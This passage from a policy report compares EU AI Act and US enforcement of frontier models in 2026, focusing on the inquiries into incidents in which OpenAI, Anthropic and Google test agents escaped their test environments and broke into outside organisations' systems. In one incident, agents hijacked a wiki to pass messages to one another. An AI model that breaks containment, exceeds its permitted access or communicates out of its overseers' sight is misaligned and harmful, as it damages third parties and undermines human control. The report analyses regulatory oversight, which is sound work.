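Stan emphasises that the Commission can now inspect any general-purpose model offered in the EU, block its sale and fine the company that offers it, wherever that company has its headquarters. On paper, this makes the Commission much more powerful than CAISI, which depends on developers' consent. The AI Office can demand the same access as a company's own engineers have, and it can use that access without letting the company watch.

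Stan adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not mention timing, and the AI Office may know of a model during its training. But a company can put the model on sale without waiting for the results, so a slow evaluation could easily end after the launch.

The powers look weaker because the AI Office may not find out when something is wrong. A request for information has to specify what the Commission wants, and officials cannot ask for an internal test they do not know about. They can fine a company for an incomplete answer only if they find out what is missing. The companies also write most of the documents that the AI Office would use to decide which model to examine. The Commission's plan to build its own test environments suggests it recognises this problem.

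The AI Office also has other sources of information. A whistleblower might reveal a test that the company left out, and a business customer might notice that a model behaves differently from its description. The July amendments also gave the AI Office the power to inspect products such as chatbots if the same company makes the product and the underlying model, with some exceptions. ChatGPT and the Claude app appear to qualify. During an inspection, officials could visit the company's premises and interview people there, according to Mondaq. These powers cover the product, but the findings could well lead officials to ask about the model.

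Both views are partly right, depending on what the AI Office is trying to establish. It is well equipped to check a claim that a company has made. If Anthropic reports that a classifier blocks 99% of a certain kind of attack, the AI Office can obtain the classifier and try the attacks. It is much less well equipped to discover what a company has not reported or does not know, including what a model does during the company's own tests, before any customer has used it. The July break-ins happened during such tests.

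## The agent incidents and the inquiries of autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during the company's own tests. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, without a person approving each step. Officials in Brussels and Washington had spent the spring arguing over which customers could safely use a restricted model. No customer was involved in these break-ins, so limits on customer access could not have prevented them.

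### The incidents and the first reports

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the usual safeguards to find the limits of their abilities, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The agents escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July.

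Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had sent a notification, which Euractiv described as made under the AI Act. On 31 July Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The duty to report serious incidents already applied, although the AI Office could not yet impose fines.

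It is less clear when the companies told the US government. No federal law imposed a comparable duty on them. OpenAI later said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, but that does not show which American agency was told first, or when. Anthropic had promised the Commerce Department in June to report malicious activity, but it is unclear whether that promise covered the behaviour of its own models in its own tests.

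Two earlier OpenAI incidents drew attention in September. In May, models had left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. That spring, agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters found that the company's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

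| Incident | What the Commission had received |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and RubyGems, May | No formal report when Euractiv asked in September, though the AI Office was in contact with the company |
| OpenAI and the German-language wiki, spring | A formal incident report, on a date the Commission would not give |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | A notification, confirmed on 23 July |
| Anthropic and three organisations | A briefing before the public disclosure of 30 July |

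The date of the wiki report matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Regnier would say only that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

Whether OpenAI broke the rules over RubyGems is less clear. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, treats the missing report as one the Act required. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says much the same but adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. The Code of Practice doesn't settle this, because its deadlines depend on consequences such as stolen weights, a death or damage to property. As The Next Web pointed out about the wiki, there is no obvious deadline for reporting an agent that gets out of a test but does no measurable harm. A regulator would still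 want to know about such a case, since the next escape might do more damage.

On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, also mentioned incidents at Meta and at independent model evaluators.

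### The Commission's further questions

The AI Office had asked companies about their general practices in August, but by October it wanted to know about the incidents themselves. On 9 October the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission. The experts also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and whether people can still monitor what the newest models are doing.

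Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. This was an investigation only in a loose sense, since the Commission was asking for information and had not opened proceedings or found a breach.

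During a visit to Lisbon on 9 and 10 November, Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists that the AI Office had also sent "specific questions" to the two companies the previous Friday (6 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a Rapporteur article.

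Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still had no complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes seemed unaware of what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). If she is right, better reporting rules would only partly help, because a company can't report an escape it has not noticed, as in the wiki case.

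Bloomberg's sources gave an earlier date for the questions, saying in December that the Commission had asked both companies in October for details of the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. This closely matches the questions Virkkunen described, so the sources may have misdated them by a week or more. But Euronews had reported formal requests by mid-October, and Bloomberg may have meant those. Virkkunen mentioned only the August requests and the questions of 6 November, so she may have counted any October letter as part of the first round.

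The better-supported date for the specific questions about the number and location of incidents is 6 November. Virkkunen is responsible for the policy and spoke within days of the event, while Bloomberg's anonymous sources were recalling it in December. It is unclear whether the AI Office also sent a separate request in October.

According to those sources, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, although the decision could slip to January. The Commission did not confirm this. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings can end in a fine, but opening them would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

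### The research exemption

Several experts doubt that the AI Act covers the break-ins, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. That exemption may give OpenAI and Anthropic a good defence. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", centred on when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. In his view, lawyers have not agreed on whether the AI Office can use its powers over a model that a company is still testing.

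The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Punto Informatico reported a narrower view from an unnamed Commission official. According to this official, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

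The narrower view would make a poor basis for a case about prevention, because a company has to assess the danger of a test before running it. If the Act applied only once the agents had escaped, OpenAI would have had no duty to take precautions when they could have helped. The Commission could ask whether the company reported the escape promptly and corrected the problem, but it could hardly ask whether the company should have foreseen the escape.

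The lifecycle view avoids this difficulty and has some support in the Act, which requires a provider to notify the Commission of a very large model even if the model is still in training. Some duties therefore plainly begin before a sale. But the Commission must also give the research exemption some effect. It could argue that the exemption protects experiments as such, while a company that intends to sell a model must still manage the risks of developing it. That argument is weaker for a model the company never meant to sell.

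This distinction matters in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI used two models. According to The Next Web, the company said the main one responsible was an internal research model that it never released. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Hardwareluxx dates the start of the attack to an evaluation on 9 July, the day OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale. An exemption for pre-market testing is difficult to apply to a model that customers can already buy.

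OpenAI could reply that Sol played the smaller part, which could reduce OpenAI's responsibility, depending on the evidence in the logs. It could also reply that the version under test lacked the safeguards of the version on sale. This is less convincing, because the Act's duties concern the model, and removing its safeguards for a test increases the risk. Sol therefore seems to be the Commission's most direct way around the exemption.

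The same question arises for Anthropic. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), its incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and some of the tests dated back to April. Mythos 5 launched only on 9 June, so the Commission would have to establish whether each model was on the market when it entered someone else's system. Virkkunen's question about which models were responsible therefore matters to the legal case.

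The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which gives the Commission another argument, though probably a weaker one. That limit seems aimed at companies that deliberately test a product outside the laboratory, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic intended to keep their models inside it. The Commission could argue that a test takes place in real-world conditions once an agent has broken into a working business. The companies could answer that an accident does not change what kind of test they were running.

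Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The alleged breach would then be the company's poor judgment of the danger rather than the test itself, so this theory depends less on how a court classifies the test. It fits the duty in Article 55 to assess systemic risks, and the Code of Practice, which both companies signed and which covers loss of control.

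Gori raised a similar point about the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He asked whether it is enough for an AI company to say it did not want something to happen, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent it. The second approach is much more useful for AI agents, because a test of intention would excuse almost every developer. No serious developer wants its agents to attack strangers.

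Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI's notification slightly weakens any claim that the Act was irrelevant to the incident. It is not a legal concession, since a company may report out of caution or to keep on good terms with its regulator.

### The case for formal proceedings

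Timing is another problem for the Commission, because all the incidents it is known to have questioned the two companies about in detail began before its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. The companies' duties already existed, so it can investigate whether they met them, but they could object to a fine for conduct that predates those powers. The Commission's legal position would be stronger if it concentrated on the period since then, for example on whether the companies' test environments are secure now and whether they answered its questions fully.

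The possible remedies also have limits. The Commission's strongest measure is to take a model off the European market, but removing GPT-5.6 would not stop OpenAI from running a dangerous test in California. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and now uses another. He suggested checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code and clarifying which safeguards regulators could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has solved a safety problem. Such safeguards would address the cause more directly than a sales ban.

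Some Europeans think the Commission has been too cautious. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the information requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. In November, three civil society groups (the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also noted that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations (Uuk).

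Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. He is one of four members from different parties who have asked the Commission for an AI liability law, according to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*. Such a law could help a business recover its losses after an agent damages its systems, whereas fines go to public funds. Pandit warned that it is not always clear whether the developer or the user of an agent is liable.

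ZDFheute calculated that 3% of OpenAI's 2025 turnover was slightly less than €400 million. A decision in 2027 would use the 2026 figure, so the maximum fine is likely to be higher. Proceedings usually take months or years. The broadcaster also reported that Brussels was not considering bans at the time.

Relations with Washington may also affect the decision. An anonymous EU official told AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States influences how it enforces the Act. This is only one remark, but it is consistent with the Commission's need for continued access to American models. The Parliament might see a mild investigation as weak, while a severe one could give President Trump another reason to accuse the EU of targeting US firms.

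### The American inquiries

In the United States, Congress was the first to respond publicly. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, lawmakers from both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow a dangerous model, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). This power would suit such incidents better than the export controls the government used in June, which restricted who could receive a model, because an agent can escape from a server that no foreigner has ever used.

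Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September (Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A Senate inquiry can make documents and testimony public, and its findings can shape a new law, but a senator can't fine a company or order it to change its tests.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is conducting a broader inquiry. An official confirmed on 30 September that it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If that is right, the break-ins can't have been the original reason for the inquiry, although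 journalists connected the two and the break-ins may have become part of it later.

Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that several US states were investigating as well. She did not name them or say which laws they were using. State inquiries could matter more than usual because the federal government has few AI rules, although the Trump administration has set out to challenge state AI laws in court.

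### The White House Accord

The White House chose another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and give a board committee responsibility for the subject, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

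Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) noted that nobody can legally enforce it. In December, officials and the companies were still settling dates for the audits.

On paper, the Accord deals with the cause of the summer's incidents more directly than the June executive order did. That order created a review of finished or nearly finished models, but the break-ins happened during development. A good auditor could visit a company, inspect its test environments and notice that one had an open connection to the internet. The AI Office has the legal power to ask similar questions, but its commissioner has said that the information it has is incomplete.

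The value of an audit depends largely on what the auditors may see and whom they tell. An auditor who reports only to the company's board can help a careful company but does little to protect the public from a careless one. The AI Act and the Code require reports to the regulator, and the Commission can fine a company for misleading it. The FTC might put some pressure on companies to follow the Accord, since it has long treated broken public promises as a possible deception of consumers, but it would first need a promise specific enough to test.

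### No visible exchange between investigators

By autumn, European and American authorities were examining some of the same events, but there is no public evidence that they exchanged information about them. Virkkunen mentioned the American state investigations but did not claim any contact with the investigators. Neither her account of the AI Office's questions nor the published reports on the FTC and Senate inquiries mention a joint request, a shared file or a regular meeting.

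Virkkunen complained that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, which suggests that it had no effective channel for learning of incidents known in Washington. The AI Office also asked how many incidents there had been and which models were involved, questions that an American investigator would probably have asked too. Officials on the two sides might still be in touch confidentially, as regulators rarely disclose such contacts during an inquiry.

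As a result, each side appears to depend mostly on what the companies tell it. OpenAI has to describe the same escape separately to the Commission, a Senate inquiry, perhaps the FTC and perhaps several states. This burdens the company and makes mistakes harder to find. If OpenAI gave one authority a full log and another an incomplete one, the two might not notice the difference.

### Astra, Argon and European access

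The developers kept restricting their newest models during the inquiries. On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk and said only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

ENISA had access to Astra soon after its launch, but it is not publicly clear whether that access included the restricted cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, so with that version alone the agency could test the refusals but would learn little about the capabilities that led OpenAI to restrict the model.

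Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access to it at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). No EU body has publicly confirmed receiving it. ZDFheute reported that ENISA tests the most important models itself but did not name them, so the report does not show whether Argon is one of them. An EU official conceded to AFP that the delay caused by the American export order could happen again.

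Virkkunen said that some of the developers' warnings about danger might be part of their marketing. She also thought that a company should not put a system on the market if it believed the system was very dangerous, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Taken literally, this would be stricter than the Code of Practice, which accepts staged access as a way to reduce a model's risks. OpenAI could say that it partly followed her advice, because it sold Astra without the functions that worried it most.

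Both releases show the limits of restricting customers' access. Such restrictions reduce the chance that a customer will misuse a model, but the developer still runs the full version on its own servers, and the models that escaped in July were full versions.

### The call to pace development

Some proposals would slow the development of such models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that safety research needed time to catch up. Soares reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea.

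In her annual State of the Union address on 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models because of their disruptive potential and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries (Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026)). She also said she would bring the leading developers together to discuss how to pace the models.

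The Commission did not go on to propose new powers. Asked about Amodei's essay, a spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The two positions are compatible only if the companies agree on pacing among themselves. The AI Act lets the Commission act against a particular model that breaks the rules or poses a serious risk, but it sets no general limit on how quickly companies may develop new ones. The EU also has few frontier developers of its own, so an agreement to slow development would need to include the United States and probably China.

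Virkkunen worried mainly about competition between companies, which she told reporters was now so intense that some might release products without enough testing, according to TVN24. She also wanted Europe to speed up work on its own foundation models so that it would not depend on American or Chinese ones. The EU was therefore asking others to slow down while trying to catch up, which American developers could easily see as self-serving. Von der Leyen's case would be more persuasive if she said how the same limits would apply to European companies.

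### The push for a global agreement

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, and surveys suggested voters' concerns about AI and data centres had contributed. The Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact, hoping that a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies would make agreement easier. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time. Virkkunen was pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations (Uuk).

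Virkkunen argued that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and are likely to happen again. This is a stronger reason for cooperation than European leaders' general appeal to shared values in June. An agent running on an American server can attack a European company within minutes, and the investigators with the logs may be in a different country from the victim.

EU officials may be expecting too much from the election. Congress can pass a law on testing or incident reports, but Trump conducts foreign negotiations and can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029. American lawmakers who favour stricter rules may also prefer to write their own rather than join a pact based on European ones. A domestic law could still help the EU indirectly by requiring an American agency to collect the kind of reports the AI Office already receives.

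Before the midterms, Trump had rejected slowing down. He vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The Financial Times reported in November that the EU had so far failed to persuade him. There is no public sign that the White House has accepted the renewed proposal or offered the EU one of its own.

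Washington accepts some international arrangements. On 25 September it announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents, along with a wider dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel is a much smaller commitment than a pact that limits development, because neither government has to change its laws or slow its companies. Canada has suggested a more ambitious international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want the EU to support it.

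## Where the two sets of rules conflict and how they could be aligned

In December 2026 an American developer with a strong new model has to think about the AI Act in Europe, a voluntary federal review in Washington, the laws of a few US states, and the chance of an export-control letter from the Commerce Department. It can usually satisfy all of them, though with some duplicated work. Complying is hard if the EU orders it to open a model to testers while a US order bars foreigners from access.

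### One model under both systems

Suppose an American company has annual revenue of $8 billion and has spent $12 billion on AI over three years. It trains a model that turns out to be very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Training uses 4 × 10^26 operations, spread evenly over 100 days. The company wants to start selling the model in the United States and the EU on the same day.

The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, which this model passes on the third day of training. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, California and New York both set their threshold at 10^26. The model passes that after 25 days. The company can calculate both dates before training starts, but it can't do the same for the federal review, which depends on a classified test of cyber capabilities. It may not learn that its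 model is a "covered frontier model" until training is nearly over and the launch is scheduled.

The two kinds of threshold also cover different models. A small model trained on the answers of a stronger one might need only 8 × 10^24 operations and still be excellent at hacking. The US government's test would cover it if the developer volunteered it. The AI Act would cover it as a systemic risk only if the Commission designated it, and the state laws would probably not cover it.

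| | EU AI Act | US federal review | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | More than 10^25 training operations, or a Commission decision | A classified cyber threshold | More than 10^26 training operations |
| Whether the developer must take part | Yes, if it supplies the model in the EU | No | Yes |
| What the authority can get | Documents, incident reports and access to the model | Access for up to 30 days before trusted partners | Incident reports and a published safety framework |
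| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | Civil fines, in New York up to $1 million for a first violation |

The Commission could bring the two sets of rules closer without a new law, because Article 51 of the AI Act lets it amend the EU's training compute threshold and add benchmarks. Raising the threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations would match the American states' threshold but would remove some models from the AI Office's supervision. Adding a test of cyber skills would bring the EU closer to the US federal government's approach. That seems the better change, because developers can improve their training methods faster than a regulator can revise a compute threshold.

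The company can carry out its EU duties and the American review in the same months, but a late finding in the review can leave little time to revise its EU report. The Code of Practice requires the company to give the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. If federal testers find a way past the safeguards on day 28 of the review, and the company strengthens the safeguards before launch, it has to rewrite that report in a few days.

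The developer may also be unable to say why. The executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, classifies the benchmarking process and subjects the government's access to nondisclosure requirements. These are probably meant to protect the developer's secrets, but under the unpublished framework they could also limit what a developer tells others. If officials gave the company classified results, passing them to Brussels could be a crime in the United States, while leaving them out could lead to an EU fine for an incomplete answer. The company's best course would be to reproduce the weakness in its own test. It could report the result freely, and the test would count towards its duty under Article 55 to test the model.

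Information doesn't move easily from the EU to the United States either. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission to protect companies' secrets, and lets it exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator only under a confidentiality arrangement. The EU and the United States have not announced such an arrangement for frontier models.

The EU and the United States differ most in their procedures for stopping a model. A company can plan around the EU's 21 days for answering preliminary findings, but not around a letter like the one that gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June. The law firm Pillsbury advises developers to keep records of their capability tests, safeguards and release decisions so that they can explain them to regulators and customers. Good records would help in either jurisdiction, but they could have helped Anthropic only if officials in Washington had read them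 within the 90 minutes.

### The state laws

The closest American counterparts to the AI Act's duties are state laws. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

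Those amendments brought New York into line with California. The original version also used a training-cost threshold of $100 million. The final version, like California's law, places the heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a developer now risks up to $1 million for its first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The two legislatures started from different positions but agreed within a few months on which developers to cover, which the EU and the US government have not done.

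Illinois lawmakers had passed a third frontier-safety measure, SB 315, by early June 2026. The sponsors of a federal bill treat it as closely related to the other two.

The company in the example would have to report serious incidents to the states, much as it does to the AI Office. It would also have to publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks, so the states require more public disclosure than the EU does. But the states can't demand access to the model, and their fines are small. For a company with $8 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $240 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

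### The effort to pre-empt state law

The state laws may not last in their present form, because Congress can pre-empt (replace or block) state rules on the same subject. An early attempt failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

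The Trump administration then put pressure on the states directly. The president's order of December 2025 created a task force to sue them and made those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In February a White House office wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state frontier AI bill written by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill used the same 10^26 threshold as California and had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

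In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, objects that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to do this (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The courts have not settled the point, and Colorado replaced its law before they ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

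Congress has the clearer power to pre-empt state laws. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. It would have required safety disclosures and incident reports and, in exchange, blocked state frontier rules for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the draft could pre-empt all three state laws and would give a statutory basis to CAISI, which the Commerce Department created.

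A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the preemption, fearing that technology companies would use it in court against other state measures. Fiefia, one of the signatories, later told a panel in Washington that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

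Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued on the same panel that differing state rules burden companies, especially small ones. This is a fair point about AI laws in general, but it is much weaker for the frontier laws, because their heaviest duties do not apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue and because New York has already copied California's definitions.

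### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would do more than any other American proposal to align the two systems, because it would give the AI Office a counterpart that enforces legal duties.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a new under secretary of commerce who would register large developers, receive their incident reports and license private inspectors. The bill uses the 10^26 threshold and adds duties as companies grow. The revenue and AI spending of the company in the example would put it in the highest tier. It would have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, and give one of the licensed inspectors continuing access to its unredacted records. The framework would have to incorporate widely accepted international approaches, so the company could probably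 reuse much of what it had written for the EU's Code of Practice.

The bill would also change how the government suspends or restricts a model. The Secretary of Commerce could do so if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines using a threshold of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Each order would have to give reasons and state the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a hearing and then go to court. The June letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, but it set no end date and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

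This section would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. BIS might still send surprise letters, because it could say that the next one was about foreign military intelligence, as the June letter partly was, and not mention catastrophe. Congress would have to mention export controls expressly to prevent this.

The first version of the bill would have barred new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would instead set federal minimum requirements in these areas and let stricter state laws stand. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and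 Trahan may go ahead without him.

A federal minimum that states can exceed suits the EU better than a freeze on state laws, because California could still move closer to the AI Act. Developers still wouldn't know who decides whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would avoid most disputes over that question.

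The Democrats will control both chambers from January, but with 56 seats in the Senate they need Republican votes to end debate on a bill, and President Trump could veto it. None of the panellists Keith reports on expected a comprehensive law within a year. American developers will therefore probably spend 2027 under binding state laws, a voluntary federal review and export controls.

### An EU evaluation and a US licence

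Now suppose the company has been selling its model in Europe for two months. The AI Office suspects that the safeguards against cyberattacks are weak, and orders the company to provide access to a version without them by 1 February. On 15 January, BIS informs the company in writing that it needs a licence before any foreign person may use the model.

Nothing like this had happened by early December 2026. The June controls ended a month before the AI Office's powers began, and the Commission told Bloomberg that it had so far only sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. But the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose its licence requirement on Anthropic, and one incident could easily alarm both governments at once.

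The EU order under Article 92 is binding. If the company refuses, it risks a fine of up to $240 million, and the AI Act contains no exception for a provider whose own government forbids access. The company would have to stop serving European customers anyway, but the AI Office could still investigate whether it had complied during the two months of sales.

Under American export rules, "foreign person" includes foreign governments and international organisations as well as individuals. The AI Office's testers would therefore need a licence even to work on the company's own machines in California, because this would count as a deemed export. A wilful violation of the 2018 export-control act is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

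On 1 February, the company can't obey both sets of rules. It would almost certainly obey the US rules, because breaking them could send its executives to prison, while breaking the EU rules risks a fine.

A licence requirement for the model would not normally stop the developer from giving Brussels its safety framework, its incident records or the scores from its own tests. The developer would have to be more careful with working exploits written by the model, because these might themselves count as controlled technology.

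It is unclear whether the Commission could then fine the company. Article 101 allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches, and the refusal would be intentional. But EU penalties must also be proportionate, and a court might well reject a large fine for obeying a criminal law, at least if the company had applied for a licence at once and supplied everything else. The Commission could not always accept this excuse, because any foreign government could then block enforcement of the AI Act simply by ordering companies not to comply.

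The Commission's more useful power is its control of the market. While the licence requirement lasts, keeping the model out of Europe costs the company nothing, because the US government has already ended European sales. Once the US government allows sales again, the Commission could, if it had grounds for a restriction, insist on testing the model before they resume. That prospect would give the company a strong reason to help the AI Office get its licence early.

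**A licence for the AI Office** looks like the best solution, because BIS's procedure suits a single known recipient with a stated purpose. BIS's rules set a target of 90 days for a decision or a referral to the president, but that period can be paused while officials wait for answers. The Commission could extend its own deadline to allow for this, but it would be less willing to let the US government decide when a European regulator may inspect a company that sells in Europe.

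**Putting the AI Office on a trusted-partner list** would be quicker. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew up such a list in only two weeks in June, and could include the office by adding one line. But his list contained only American institutions, and he could change it at any time, perhaps in the middle of an evaluation.

**Testing by US persons** does not itself need a licence if it takes place in the United States. The Commission may hire outside evaluators, so an American firm could run the tests and report back. Mayer Brown notes that the June exemption also covered the foreign employees of listed organisations, so a listed American firm could have assigned its European engineers to the tests. The report to Brussels would have to leave out any controlled information. It could give a score of 22 steps out of 32, for example, but might have to omit the method for step 19. The Commission's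 independence rules might also exclude the firm.

**Relying on CAISI's results** would require no new access, but it is the weakest of these options. Some of the results may be classified, and CAISI has instructions to resist burdensome foreign regulation. BIS and Anthropic both cited CAISI's work on the June order to support opposite conclusions, so a European official would want to see the tests. Legally, the Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92, and it is doubtful that another government's findings would count as one.

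The company could also ask an American court to rule that remote testing is not an export. BIS's older opinions would support its case, but the ruling would probably come long after the AI Office's deadline.

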